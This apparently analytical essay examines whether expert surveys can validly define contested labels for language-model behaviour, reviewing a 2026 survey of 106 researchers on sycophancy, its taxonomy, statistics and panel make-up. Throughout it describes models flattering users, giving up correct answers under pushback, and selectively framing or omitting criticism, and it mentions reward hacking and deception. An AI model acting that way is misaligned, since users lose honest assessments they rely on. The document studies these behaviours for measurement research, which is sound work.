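# Can expert vignette surveys validly define contested categories of AI behaviour?

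## The disputed labels and the method of asking experts

In an expert vignette survey, researchers show specialists short example cases and ask which of them fall under a given label. They use the answers to set the label's boundaries. In AI research, the method could be applied to labels for unwanted behaviour in language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sycophancy broadly means excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Reward hacking broadly means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Deception can mean anything from a false statement to a deliberate plan to mislead. The exact boundary of each label is disputed, and asking experts seems a sensible way to settle it.

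Suppose a user shares a short story with a weak ending and asks a model for an opinion. The model praises the dialogue and doesn't mention the ending, and the user goes away pleased. Some people would call that sycophancy, since the user wanted an assessment and got comfort. Others would call it tact, which teachers practise every day, and would add that nothing in the reply was false. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate a one-sentence version of the case, in which the model's response "omits feedback that could negatively affect the user's feelings". On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), the average rating was 0.39, barely on the sycophantic side of neutral. The standard deviation was 1.67, so one standard deviation either side of the average runs from about −1.3 to +2.1. The average was close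 to neutral because the researchers disagreed about the case, not because they shared a view that it was neutral.

### What an unclear label costs

Sycophancy is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute or category that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. To study one, a team needs an operationalisation, which is a concrete procedure for detecting or measuring it. Two teams can choose very different procedures and still use the same word. SycEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule), asks a model mathematical and medical questions, disputes its answers and records whether it gives way. ELEPHANT, another benchmark, collects a model's replies to people who want personal advice and compares them with human replies, looking for extra validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's account of events. Google's Gemini was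 the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. If both benchmarks measured the same quantity, at least one would have to be faulty. Ye and colleagues think it more likely that they measure different behaviours. That seems right, but a reader who sees only the phrase "sycophancy rate" has no way to know that.

Remedies run into the same difficulty. Training a model on examples in which it keeps to a correct answer under pressure may well stop it from giving way on facts, but that is no reason to expect less flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, so a developer might want to train the warmth out. Doing so could also remove the comfort that a distressed user ought to get. How much warmth should be removed depends on where sycophancy starts.

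Companies have used the same terms in their public commitments. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to reduce sycophancy. The model was still substantially sycophantic when giving advice on ELEPHANT, which does not contradict OpenAI's report. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, a public description of how its models should behave, dealt mainly with models that change their stance to please the user. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, a similar document for Claude, treats sycophancy more as a failure of character that harms the user's wellbeing, alongside flattery and manipulation. According to Ye and colleagues, neither company clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or omission. A model that doesn't mention a story's bad ending therefore doesn't clearly violate either company's commitments.

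The labels also overlap. Some researchers have classed sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, and others have classed it as deception because a sycophantic reply can leave the user with a false belief. The same reply could in principle be called sycophancy, reward hacking or deception in three different literatures.

Sycophancy is not unusually badly defined. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either no stated definition of their target or a contested one. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they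 measured what their makers said they did. Benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make models act in line with human intentions and values, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

That 59% is a rough figure, though only a very large error would eliminate the problem. "Contested" is itself an expert judgement, and when pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) averaged a moderate .524 across the questions. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

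Test builders usually fill the gap with their own judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found 36 that distinguish degrees of harm. Fourteen of the 36 had a principled reason for the grading. The rest relied on their developers' ad hoc judgement, on labels from a language model, or on no stated reason. A survey of a hundred specialists would be worth running if it improved on these methods.

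### From example cases to a boundary

To draw a boundary by survey, a team first collects candidate behaviours from published papers, incident reports or chat logs. Ye and colleagues took theirs from a review of 70 papers. A literature review misses behaviours that nobody has written about, so the choice of source limits what the survey can find. The team then writes the cases, which need to include clear examples, doubtful ones and clear counterexamples, such as a model that corrects a user's mistake. Without the counterexamples, the team could not tell a discerning expert from one who says yes to every case.

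Next, the researchers decide who counts as an expert and recruit participants. The sycophancy survey required participants to have written at least one paper on sycophancy or a closely related topic. The experts then rate the cases independently, either with a yes or no or on a graded scale. They preferably see the cases in random order, so that the same early cases don't influence everyone's later answers.

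Finally, the team needs a rule for turning the ratings into a boundary. The omitted criticism, with an average of 0.39, counts as sycophantic if the average only has to be above the neutral midpoint, but not if it has to reach 1. The team could instead require two thirds of the experts to give a positive rating. The ratings alone don't determine which rule to use, so a paper that reports a boundary without its rule gives an incomplete definition.

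The cases can take three forms. A behaviour description is a single sentence about a type of behaviour, with no conversation or context. A vignette is a short written case that includes a situation. For example, the user might be a beginner who wants to submit the story to a magazine tomorrow and has asked for frank comments. If the user were instead a grieving parent who wrote the story for a funeral, many experts would presumably change their answer, even though the model's reply is identical. A real transcript contains the whole exchange as it happened. Experts don't have to guess what the model wrote, but they have to read a lot of irrelevant material, and the researcher cannot change a fact in the transcript without making it partly fictional.

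Ye and colleagues used descriptions of behaviour, so their study is not strictly a vignette survey. An expert who reads that a model omits feedback has to imagine the user, the request and how serious the fault is. Two experts may therefore disagree only because they imagined different scenes.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. In an expert survey, reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of the same cases agree. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the meaning people give to a measurement or classification. Kearns (2025) illustrates the difference in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writing that users care whether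 a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

A survey can have perfect reliability and poor validity. Suppose ten experts read twenty transcripts to identify the sycophantic ones, and all ten mark the eight in which the model agrees with the user. Another panel with the same habits would reproduce the result. But in five of the eight the user was right, and a model that agrees with a correct statement is not agreeing excessively. The experts have reliably identified agreement, but only three of the eight cases are sycophancy as they themselves would define it. Finding this error requires checking the users' claims, because no further statistics on the ratings would reveal it.

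*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the modern idea of construct validity, describes a similar clinical case. A psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid. Questioning reveals that the patient was rather easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which swayed the rating. "Compulsive rigidity" refers to a range of dispositions in the patient, not to the impression the patient makes on psychiatrists. The rating is therefore another piece of fallible evidence about the construct, and it has no special authority over a test unless someone has already shown that psychiatrists judge the trait well.

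### Panels, test items and construct validity

Psychologists and educators have nevertheless relied on expert panels for decades, mostly to establish content validity. A test has content validity if its items fairly sample the whole domain the tester is interested in. An arithmetic test with no division questions, for example, lacks some content validity. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, note that test content is one of five forms of validity evidence in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966.

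The usual procedure is close to an expert survey in miniature. For *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a study of a questionnaire for medical students, ten experts rated every item as essential, useful but not essential, or not essential. The researchers then computed a content validity ratio that Lawshe proposed in 1975:

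CVR = (Nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and Nₑ the number who chose "essential". The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if exactly half do, and +1 if everybody does. With ten experts the researchers required a ratio of at least 0.62, so an item needed nine votes (0.8) to be kept, because eight give only (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. The experts also rated each item's relevance on a four-point scale. An item passed this second test if at least 78% of them chose one of the top two ratings, so eight out of ten was enough.

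How to summarise a whole test is less settled. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers were computing the index in two ways without saying which they used. Some counted only the items that all the experts approved, while others averaged the items' separate scores. If nine of ten experts approve every item and the tenth objects to every item, the average is 0.9 and the count is zero.

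Expert surveys thus have a respectable precedent in such panels, but panel members judge whether items fit a construct that the test's developers have already described. In a survey about sycophancy, the researchers lack that description and hope to get it from the answers. Cronbach and Meehl say explicitly that content validation works only where people accept the domain of items as defining the thing to be measured. They hold that the investigator has to turn to construct validity when neither such a domain nor any outside standard is accepted as adequate.

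Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this kind of argument with a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. X could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. Further investigation shows that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aims or values. The first two results fit anxiety, and the lack of the other correlations makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network, and they think a construct has as much meaning as its network gives it.

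Doing the same for sycophancy would mean stating what else should be true of a model with a high score. Such a model might concede more to an opinion when the user holds it than when a third party does, and training on users' approval might raise the score. Ignorance of the subject alone should not raise it. Expert ratings could be one part of such a network. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 advice and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

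Two further examples from Cronbach and Meehl bear on surveys of experts. In the first, two researchers both talk about aggressiveness, but A means open assault and B includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not, and more data cannot help until they agree on a theory. Two researchers who differ over the omitted criticism are in much the same position. The second example is more encouraging. People first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt as hot and cold. It then proved more regular than the human sense of temperature, a theory of heat explained why, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Crude human judgement can therefore be a legitimate starting point, as long as something better can later overrule it.

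### Four meanings of "define"

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that helps show where expert surveys fit in defining and measuring a concept. A background concept is everything that different people have in mind when they use a term. Researchers can design and check a measuring instrument only after they have a systematised concept, which is one explicit definition chosen for a stated purpose. Expert survey ratings are evidence about the background concept. What it would take to get from these ratings to an explicit definition depends on what "define" means, and people use the word for at least four different tasks.

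One way to define a term is to report how experts use it, as a dictionary does. Such a definition succeeds if the sample represents the field and the result predicts how specialists outside the sample would classify new cases. Experts don't have to agree, because the definition can report that they are split, for example over whether the term covers omitted criticism.

Adopting a convention is a decision, so it cannot be true or false. Researchers might agree, for example, to use "sycophancy" only for abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and to give omitted criticism another name. The convention succeeds if people follow it, if separate teams sort the same cases in the same way, and if results from different laboratories become comparable. A survey can help by finding a definition that most of the field could accept, though a bare majority is a poor basis for a convention that the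 minority must also follow.

Claiming that a definition identifies a real kind of behaviour is much more ambitious. It means that the behaviours under the label belong together because of something in the models, such as a common cause, so that what researchers learn about one carries over to the others. If the claim is true, models that leave out criticism of a story should be more likely than other models to give way on facts, and a treatment for one fault should also reduce the other. Expert agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for these predictions to hold.

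A definition can also be a boundary that somebody chooses to serve a purpose. The March 2026 version of California's SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children's safety, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Such a boundary succeeds if it includes the behaviours that do the damage and excludes most of the harmless ones. Experts' opinions about which replies are "sycophantic" do not show whether it does. Somebody would have to find out whether writers who hear no criticism make worse decisions. A regulator and a developer might also reasonably draw the line in different places if one can tolerate more false alarms than the other.

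## The 2026 survey of 106 researchers on sycophancy

Ye and colleagues collected 70 papers on sycophancy and noted how each defined and measured it. They then built a taxonomy around two distinctions. The first is between sycophancy towards the user's positions and sycophancy towards the user as a person. A position may be verifiable, such as a date or a sum, or subjective, such as a view of who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Person-directed sycophancy concerns either the user's traits, as when a model calls someone brilliant, or the user's emotions. The second distinction is between explicit sycophancy, which the model puts into words, such as "You're right", and implicit sycophancy, which works through framing, tone or omission, such as leaving out counterarguments to the user's view.

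Combining the four targets with the two manners of expression gives eight cells. For example, a model that does not mention a short story's bad ending falls into the implicit cell for emotions.

Two authors independently decided which cells each paper covered, with a kappa of .652. Where they differed, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a third coder and resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. A paper could cover several cells. Two papers covered none because they did not operationalise a particular type of behaviour.

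| Target of the sycophancy | Papers covering explicit forms | Papers covering implicit forms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable positions | 44 | 11 |
| Subjective positions | 30 | 16 |
| The user's traits | 13 | 1 |
| The user's emotions | 10 | 5 |

Twenty-seven of the 70 papers deal only with explicit agreement on verifiable matters. Just 18 cover any person-directed behaviour, and all 18 also cover positions. The one paper on implicit treatment of the user's traits is conceptual, covers all eight cells and isn't tied to any benchmark.

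Convenience probably explains much of this. To test for explicit agreement on facts, a researcher needs questions with known answers, a script that challenges the model ("Are you sure?") and a count of how often it gives way. There is no equivalent set of correct answers for tone. Ye and colleagues list ten ways of eliciting sycophancy from a model. Only one, which compares the model's replies to people seeking advice with replies written by humans, can detect implicit person-directed behaviour.

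The counts therefore show which behaviours researchers have found worth measuring, or easy to measure. A researcher who has only counted how often models abandon their answers might still consider flattery sycophantic, so Ye and colleagues surveyed researchers about which behaviours they would call sycophantic.

### The 24 descriptions

The authors drafted 24 behaviour descriptions from the papers they had reviewed, then revised the descriptions over several rounds. Fifteen describe behaviour that might be sycophantic, such as "The model mirrors the user's communication style." The other nine describe behaviour the authors regarded as non-sycophantic, such as a response that "corrects errors that appeared in the user's input".

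The 106 respondents, 47 of whom had written a paper in the review, rated every description on the scale from −3 to +3, where zero meant that the behaviour was neither sycophantic nor the opposite. The descriptions came in four blocks of six, in random order. The respondents then said how far they agreed with four general statements about sycophancy.

The researchers agreed on the general statements far more than on the cases. Of the 106, 100 (94.3%) thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current AI systems, and two disagreed. Most (88.7%) agreed that its main cause is training on human preferences, which uses people's judgements of replies to adjust the model, and 74.5% said that users prefer sycophantic replies.

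The table gives the average ratings of the 15 possibly sycophantic behaviours, with the cell in which the authors placed each one.

| Behaviour | Target and manner | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after pushback | position, explicit | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Reflects the user's stance against ethical judgement | position, explicit | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Selects information that supports the user's opinion | position, implicit | 1.75 | 1.33 |
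| Praises the user without warrant | person, explicit | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Affirms feelings as valid, appropriate or not | person, explicit | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| Matches the user's certainty whatever the evidence | ambiguous | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Shifts towards the user's side in personal conflicts | position, explicit | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| Gives only the user's reading of a subjective matter | position, implicit | 1.11 | 1.32 |
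| Hedges in the direction of the user's opinion | position, implicit | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Omits feedback that could hurt | person, implicit | 0.39 | 1.67 |
| Uses deferential language | person, implicit | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Expresses excitement about the conversation | person, explicit | −0.16 | 1.27 |
| Mirrors the user's communication style | person, implicit | −0.27 | 1.17 |
| Writes more simply for users who seem less educated | person, implicit | −0.56 | 1.39 |
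| Has a generally positive tone | person, implicit | −0.64 | 1.34 |

The highest-rated behaviour is also the most studied in the literature. But selective presentation of information, which is implicit and much less studied, scored within 0.4 of it and level with unwarranted praise. A benchmark that only counts abandoned answers therefore misses behaviour the panel considered clearly sycophantic.

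Eleven of the 15 behaviours count as sycophantic if an average above zero is enough, but only eight do if the average has to reach 1, which excludes hedging, omitted feedback and deference. Ye and colleagues do not pick a cut-off.

The experts also differed on every item. Even the ratings for giving up a correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.35, on a scale six points long. One expert's ratings predicted another's poorly, although the order of the items' average ratings was stable.

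### The counterexamples

Ye and colleagues reversed the signs of the nine non-sycophantic items for their analysis. With the original signs restored, staying consistent on moral issues scored −1.26, correcting the user's errors −1.10 and giving balanced information −1.09. The negative scores are expected, but they are surprisingly mild, since correcting a user's mistake is about as plain a counterexample to sycophancy as anyone could write. All three items had standard deviations of about 2.1, larger than for any behaviour in the table. Some respondents may have been unsure what the negative half of the scale meant, as five of them reported afterwards.

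The counterexample closest to neutral, at −0.14, was a model that changes from an incorrect position to a correct one after pushback. The description doesn't give the reason for the change. The model may have corrected a mistake that the user pointed out, as a good model would. But if the user only wrote "I don't think so", it may have deferred to the user just as much as a model that switches to a wrong answer, and reached the correct answer by luck.

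Existing benchmarks have trouble with the same case. SycEval counts a change to the correct answer as "progressive sycophancy". *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, scores warranted corrections separately from capitulation. In a comparison in *FIGS*, nine of 40 replies that SycEval's method flagged were valid corrections. The comparison also covered SYCON Bench, which records whether a model keeps its stance through five rounds of scripted pushback. In scenarios where an update could be warranted, 14 of the 25 changes of stance were correct updates. A team that followed the experts' average would not count these warranted changes as sycophancy, so its model rankings could differ.

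### Explicitness and the user as a person

Ye and colleagues then asked whether the position of a behaviour in the taxonomy predicted its rating. Four of the authors had scored each description for how much it concerned the user's position, how much it concerned the user as a person, and how explicit it was. Subtracting the person score from the position score gave one number per description, and explicitness gave another. A regression that allowed for differences between respondents and between descriptions produced this equation:

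predicted rating = 0.905 + 0.260R + 0.235E − 0.270RE

R is high when a behaviour concerns positions and low when it concerns the person. E is high when the behaviour is explicit. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average description.

The last term, the interaction, makes the effect of explicitness depend on whether the behaviour is directed at the person or at their position. For a clearly person-directed behaviour, R is −1, and each standard deviation of explicitness adds 0.235 + 0.270, or about 0.5, to the rating. The predicted rating rises from 0.14 at one standard deviation below average explicitness to 1.15 at one above. For a clearly position-directed behaviour, R is +1, so the two terms in E almost cancel out and the prediction barely changes, from 1.20 to 1.13. The experts therefore considered siding with a user's opinion sycophantic whether the model did it openly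 or by omission, but considered behaviour directed at the user as a person sycophantic only when it was explicit.

The interaction was statistically significant (p = .027), but it rests on a comparison of 24 descriptions, and surveying another hundred experts would not have increased that number. The authors classed only four of the person-directed descriptions as explicit, and one of these, excitement about the conversation, scored below zero. The two that scored highest describe praise as "unwarranted" and affirmation as given whether or not it is appropriate, so the experts may have been responding partly to those words.

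The result also depends on how the analysts treat the scale. It held when they reduced each rating to sycophantic or not. The predicted share of "sycophantic" answers rose from 37.9% to 71.8% for person-directed behaviours as they became more explicit, and stayed at about 73% for position-directed ones. When the analysts instead set all negative ratings to zero, the interaction pointed the same way but was no longer significant (p = .108). The same happened when they added finer distinctions between verifiable and subjective positions and between traits and emotions (p = .184), although these distinctions did not help predict the ratings. The natural way to test the interaction would be to use a second set of descriptions written by other people.

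### The factor analyses

The regression compares descriptions with one another, while factor analysis uses differences between respondents to identify which answers go together. If all experts had the same idea of sycophancy and differed only in strictness, an expert who rated flattery above the group's average would tend to rate hedging above average too, and a single factor, strictness, would account for most of the correlations. If experts instead had one threshold for positions and a separate one for the treatment of people, the answers would fall into two groups.

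Ye and colleagues ran confirmatory factor analyses, which test structures the analyst has specified in advance. They judged fit by two common measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) should be at least .95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit, should be no more than .06.

| Structure tested | CFI | RMSEA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .600 | .105 | Poor fit |
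| Position and person | .643 | .100 | Better than one factor, still poor |
| Explicit and implicit | .599 | .106 | No better than one factor |
| Four factors, combining both distinctions | .658 | .099 | Invalid: negative variances |
| Eight factors, one per cell | — | — | No standard errors could be computed |

The last two models may have failed partly because 106 respondents are few for models of that size. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the simple models, which are far from the thresholds.

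The authors also divided the descriptions into four groups, by target and explicitness, and used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently the answers within each group rose and fell together. Questionnaire designers usually hope for an alpha of about .7, but the four values ranged from −.104 to .328. Ye and colleagues attribute the negative value to a mixture of sycophantic and non-sycophantic items in one group, whose ratings diverge. That explanation is odd, because they had already reversed the ratings of the non-sycophantic items to align them with the rest. The items in that group were probably almost unrelated.

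The poor fit of the one-factor model counts against the idea that the experts share a single concept and differ only in how strictly they apply it. The sum of an expert's 24 ratings is therefore not a valid measure of how broadly that expert defines sycophancy. Some of the misfit could still come from respondents interpreting the negative half of the scale differently, and the analysis cannot separate that from real differences in concept.

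Ye and colleagues defend the taxonomy by saying that it classifies behaviours and was never meant to model how experts think. This is fair, since a classification of behaviours need not match the pattern of experts' ratings. But then the ratings cannot do much to confirm the taxonomy either, and Ye and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that the survey confirms the explicit–implicit distinction as "a primary axis of disagreement" for person-directed behaviours. The regression shows that explicit behaviours have higher average ratings, but all 106 experts could agree in rating them higher. The factor analysis does examine differences between experts, and it found no separate explicit–implicit dimension. The position–person distinction has slightly better support, since separating the two improved the fit.

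An exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groupings that aren't specified in advance, might have shown how the experts' views do divide. The paper mentions such analyses in its appendix but reports only the confirmatory ones.

### The authors' conclusion

Ye and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of behaviours, which researchers should name separately. A benchmark that measures whether models abandon correct answers should be described as measuring explicit sycophancy on verifiable positions, so that nobody takes a good score as evidence about flattery. The survey supports this conclusion by showing that researchers disagree in their judgements as well as in their published definitions. Ye and colleagues do not use the averages to decide which behaviours are sycophancy. Of the four kinds of definition, the survey comes closest to a report of usage, and it found that usage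 is largely divided.

The conflicting results of SycEval and ELEPHANT are a strong reason to use different labels, regardless of the survey's statistics. It is less certain that the experts hold different concepts. Their averages would also fit a single concept with clear central cases and many borderline ones, just as people agree on who is very tall but disagree about who is tall. The failure of the one-factor model is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but a single concept can have borderline cases along more than one dimension.

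### Replies and later work

The survey came out as a preprint in May 2026, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) still cited it as a preprint in November. By then several researchers had responded to it or moved on to related questions.

Schessl (2026) makes the bluntest objection in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*. He accepts that expert agreement is low, but argues that an eight-cell taxonomy only moves the boundary question to another axis. The objection has some merit, because anyone who sorts a reply into "person, explicit" still has to decide whether its praise was excessive, and the taxonomy doesn't help with that.

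Schessl proposes to avoid the label by treating a conversation like a materials test, in which the user's pushback is the load and a change of stance by the model is the fracture. He uses numerical representations of the text to measure how the meaning of the replies changes from turn to turn across 7,800 conversations. However, someone still has to decide whether the model changed its stance, and Schessl uses a language model for this. In a check with a second model as judge, the two agreed well on debates (kappa .88) but poorly on questions with false presuppositions (kappa .36), so the disagreement about boundaries recurs between the judges.

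Two members of the survey team also worked on *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure unwarranted praise. The paper cites this as one of the behaviours that experts most consistently recognised as sycophantic. Its method estimates how much praise a reply contains and how much the situation warrants, and counts only the excess. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the user's expected ability. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum can therefore get a "Great job!" that would be excessive for an engineer.

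The word "unwarranted" in the survey told the experts that the praise was undeserved, so they only had to say whether such praise is sycophantic, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues had to decide when praise is undeserved. Two of them labelled 1,000 replies and reached a kappa of .742. They then gave replies to two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, along with a definition of praise but no training in the scoring method. The teachers' kappa with each other was .581, and their average kappa with the researchers was .454. This agreement is well above chance but well short of a shared standard. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that no universally correct threshold exists, so their method leaves the settings adjustable for, say, a children's tutor or a professional adviser.

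*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also treats sycophancy as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It sorts replies into five levels by how far they validate the user's perspective, as the user perceives it. Five levels give more information than a single label, but a developer who wants to fix the problem still has to choose the level at which validation becomes excessive.

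Nobody appears to have repeated the classification survey. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports the survey closest in size, completed by 249 experts, but it asked for forecasts rather than classifications. The experts read about an experiment in which people made decisions with a chatbot's help, and predicted the results. In an optional last part, they predicted the effect in each of 30 tasks, assuming the chatbot was sycophantic on average, for a chance to win a $100 gift card. The organisers could compare every forecast with what the experiment's participants later did. Ye and colleagues had no such results to show whether an average of 0.39 for omitted feedback was too high or too low.

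## How the choice of experts affects the result

The average of 0.39 for omitted criticism comes from 106 researchers. A different group of about that size might have produced a different average, depending on how these 106 came to take the survey.

Survey researchers distinguish the population, meaning everyone they want to draw conclusions about, from the sampling frame, the list they recruit from. For a survey of doctors, the frame could be a medical register. Nobody keeps a register of sycophancy researchers, so a team has to compile its own list. If it lists only published researchers, for instance, the survey will miss engineers who tune commercial chatbots and never publish.

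The result can also be skewed by who replies. Suppose the list names 200 researchers, half of whom consider omitted criticism sycophantic. If 60% of that half reply but only 30% of the other half do, perhaps because the topic interests them less, the team receives 60 yeses and 30 noes and reports a two-thirds majority, although the full list is evenly split. Inviting more people wouldn't help if the two halves still replied at different rates. Because the team knows that 110 people did not reply, it can limit the possible error. The true share of yeses must lie between 30%, if all 110 would have said no, and 85%, if all would have said yes. Calculating this range requires knowing how many people were invited.

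Snowball recruitment, in which respondents suggest further respondents, helps find experts when no list of them exists. But researchers tend to suggest people they know, such as co-authors and former students, who have often learned to use a term in the same way. Well-connected researchers are also more likely to be nominated than those who work alone.

### Recruiting the sycophancy panel

To recruit experts, Ye and colleagues emailed the researchers who wrote the 70 papers in their review, then widened the search to anyone with a paper or preprint on sycophancy or a closely related topic, such as personalisation or learning from human preferences. They also asked respondents to nominate up to five other experts and ran an open sign-up on social media.

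They do not report a response rate or how many respondents came by each route. A single response rate would mean little for a survey with an open sign-up, but they could have given one for the authors they emailed. They do acknowledge that non-response bias is possible and that industry and non-English-speaking research communities are under-represented.

Of the 106 respondents, 89 (84%) worked in academia. Most worked in the United States (72, or 67.9%), followed by Britain with nine and China with seven. Only 11 worked in industry, although companies decide how to train the chatbots and what their public commitments on sycophancy cover. Almost half had their highest degree in computer science or AI. Only one had a degree in philosophy and one in linguistics, although the survey was about where a word applies. The panel looks much like the academic literature on sycophancy, as one would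 expect from how the team recruited it.

### Authors as judges of their own material

Of the 106 respondents, 47 had written at least one of the reviewed papers, and the survey team based its 24 descriptions on those same papers. This makes the exercise partly circular. If a respondent has published a benchmark that treats abandoning a correct answer as sycophancy, and then rates that behaviour +3, the rating repeats the benchmark's definition and is not independent evidence for it. The team that wrote the descriptions had prior commitments too, since two of its members had helped create ELEPHANT, which counts extra validation as sycophancy.

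Comparing the 47 authors with the other 59 respondents would have shown how much this matters, but Ye and colleagues report no such comparison. Their published averages do allow a rough check. Giving up a correct answer averaged 2.132. Even if all 47 authors had given it the maximum of 3, the others would still have averaged

(106 × 2.132 − 47 × 3) / 59 ≈ 1.44

so the behaviour does not owe its place on the sycophantic side to its own researchers. The check is much less reassuring for omitted criticism. With its average of 0.39, the same calculation gives −1.69 for the non-authors. That extreme split is very unlikely, but the published figures do not rule out a large gap between the two groups.

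A survey of people who publish on sycophancy can show how they use the word. Their ratings are weaker evidence that the literature has defined sycophancy correctly, because the raters wrote that literature.

### Differences between kinds of researcher

Ye and colleagues compared respondents by research area. The 21 normative researchers work on ethics, philosophy or concepts, and the 78 sociotechnical researchers study AI with the methods of psychology and other social sciences. Respondents could choose several areas, and 47.2% chose at least two. The table compares the average ratings that respondents who chose each area gave to four groups of descriptions with the ratings from respondents who did not choose that area.

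| Descriptions | Normative | Others | p | Sociotechnical | Others | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, explicit | 0.776 | 0.253 | .001 | 0.427 | 0.161 | .041 |
| Position, implicit | 0.794 | 0.565 | .221 | 0.705 | 0.345 | .013 |
| Person, explicit | 0.988 | 0.494 | .010 | 0.670 | 0.375 | .079 |
| Person, implicit | −0.259 | −0.370 | .239 | −0.251 | −0.617 | .022 |

A panel's average depends on how many members it has of each kind. If w is the share of normative researchers, the average for explicit position items is

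w × 0.776 + (1 − w) × 0.253

In the actual panel, 21 of the 106 experts were normative researchers, so w was about 0.2 and the average comes to 0.36. If normative researchers had made up half the panel, the average would have been 0.51, even if no one's views had changed.

A shift of 0.15 is small on a scale that spans six points, but some behaviours have average ratings so close to zero that a change in the panel's membership could change how they are classified. Without sociotechnical researchers, the panel's average for implicit person-directed items would be −0.62 instead of −0.35. If the rating for deferential language fell by the same 0.27, it would drop from 0.21 to just below zero, and a rule that classes every behaviour with a positive average as sycophantic would no longer include it.

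Ye and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and warn against reading too much into them, since the normative group is small and the areas overlap. They compared four research areas on four groups of descriptions, which makes 16 tests. A common correction for multiple tests divides the usual significance threshold of .05 by 16, giving about .003. Only the difference between normative and other researchers on explicit position items remains significant at that threshold.

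The meaning of that difference is also unclear. The averages in the comparison match the published item ratings only if the nine counterexamples kept their original signs, but Ye and colleagues say they reversed them. With reversed signs, the ten explicit position items would average about 1.19, not 0.36. Failing to reverse the signs would also explain the negative alpha for the three implicit position items, one of which is a counterexample. Five of the ten explicit position items are counterexamples, such as correcting the user's errors. Normative researchers may therefore have scored higher because they judged models that side with the user more harshly, because they were less sure that correcting a user is the opposite of sycophancy, or both. Ye and colleagues interpret the difference as a stricter standard for explicit behaviour, which fits only the first explanation. Separate averages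 for the counterexamples would show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Technical and governance researchers did not differ significantly from the rest. Sector, education and country did not change the way explicitness affected the ratings. The field of a respondent's degree appeared to matter when the analysts used 21 categories, many with only one or two people, but not when they merged these into four (p = .081). The one other significant result was that people in different sectors held different views on whether users prefer sycophantic replies.

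These null results are only weak evidence that the panel's make-up does not affect the result. With 17 respondents outside academia, divided among industry, government and non-profit organisations, the survey could have detected only a very large difference between sectors. Ye and colleagues also found no demographic differences in "rating severity", each respondent's average over all 24 items. The size of the group averages suggests that the counterexamples were reverse-scored in this analysis. If so, an expert who rated every item +1, including the correction of errors, would score only 0.25. The average would then measure how well a respondent separates the sycophantic items from the counterexamples, and two groups could have the same average even if one defined sycophancy much more broadly.

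### A survey with a list to sample from

Experimental economists have a similar dispute about the word "deception". Their journals generally refuse studies that deceive participants, but researchers disagree about whether the ban covers leaving out information or choosing words that invite a false belief. In 2018, three economists surveyed their own profession on this question. They started from a public database's list of authors in the field, which includes anyone with at least five papers in the database's bulletin on experimental economics, and junior authors with at least a quarter of their papers there.

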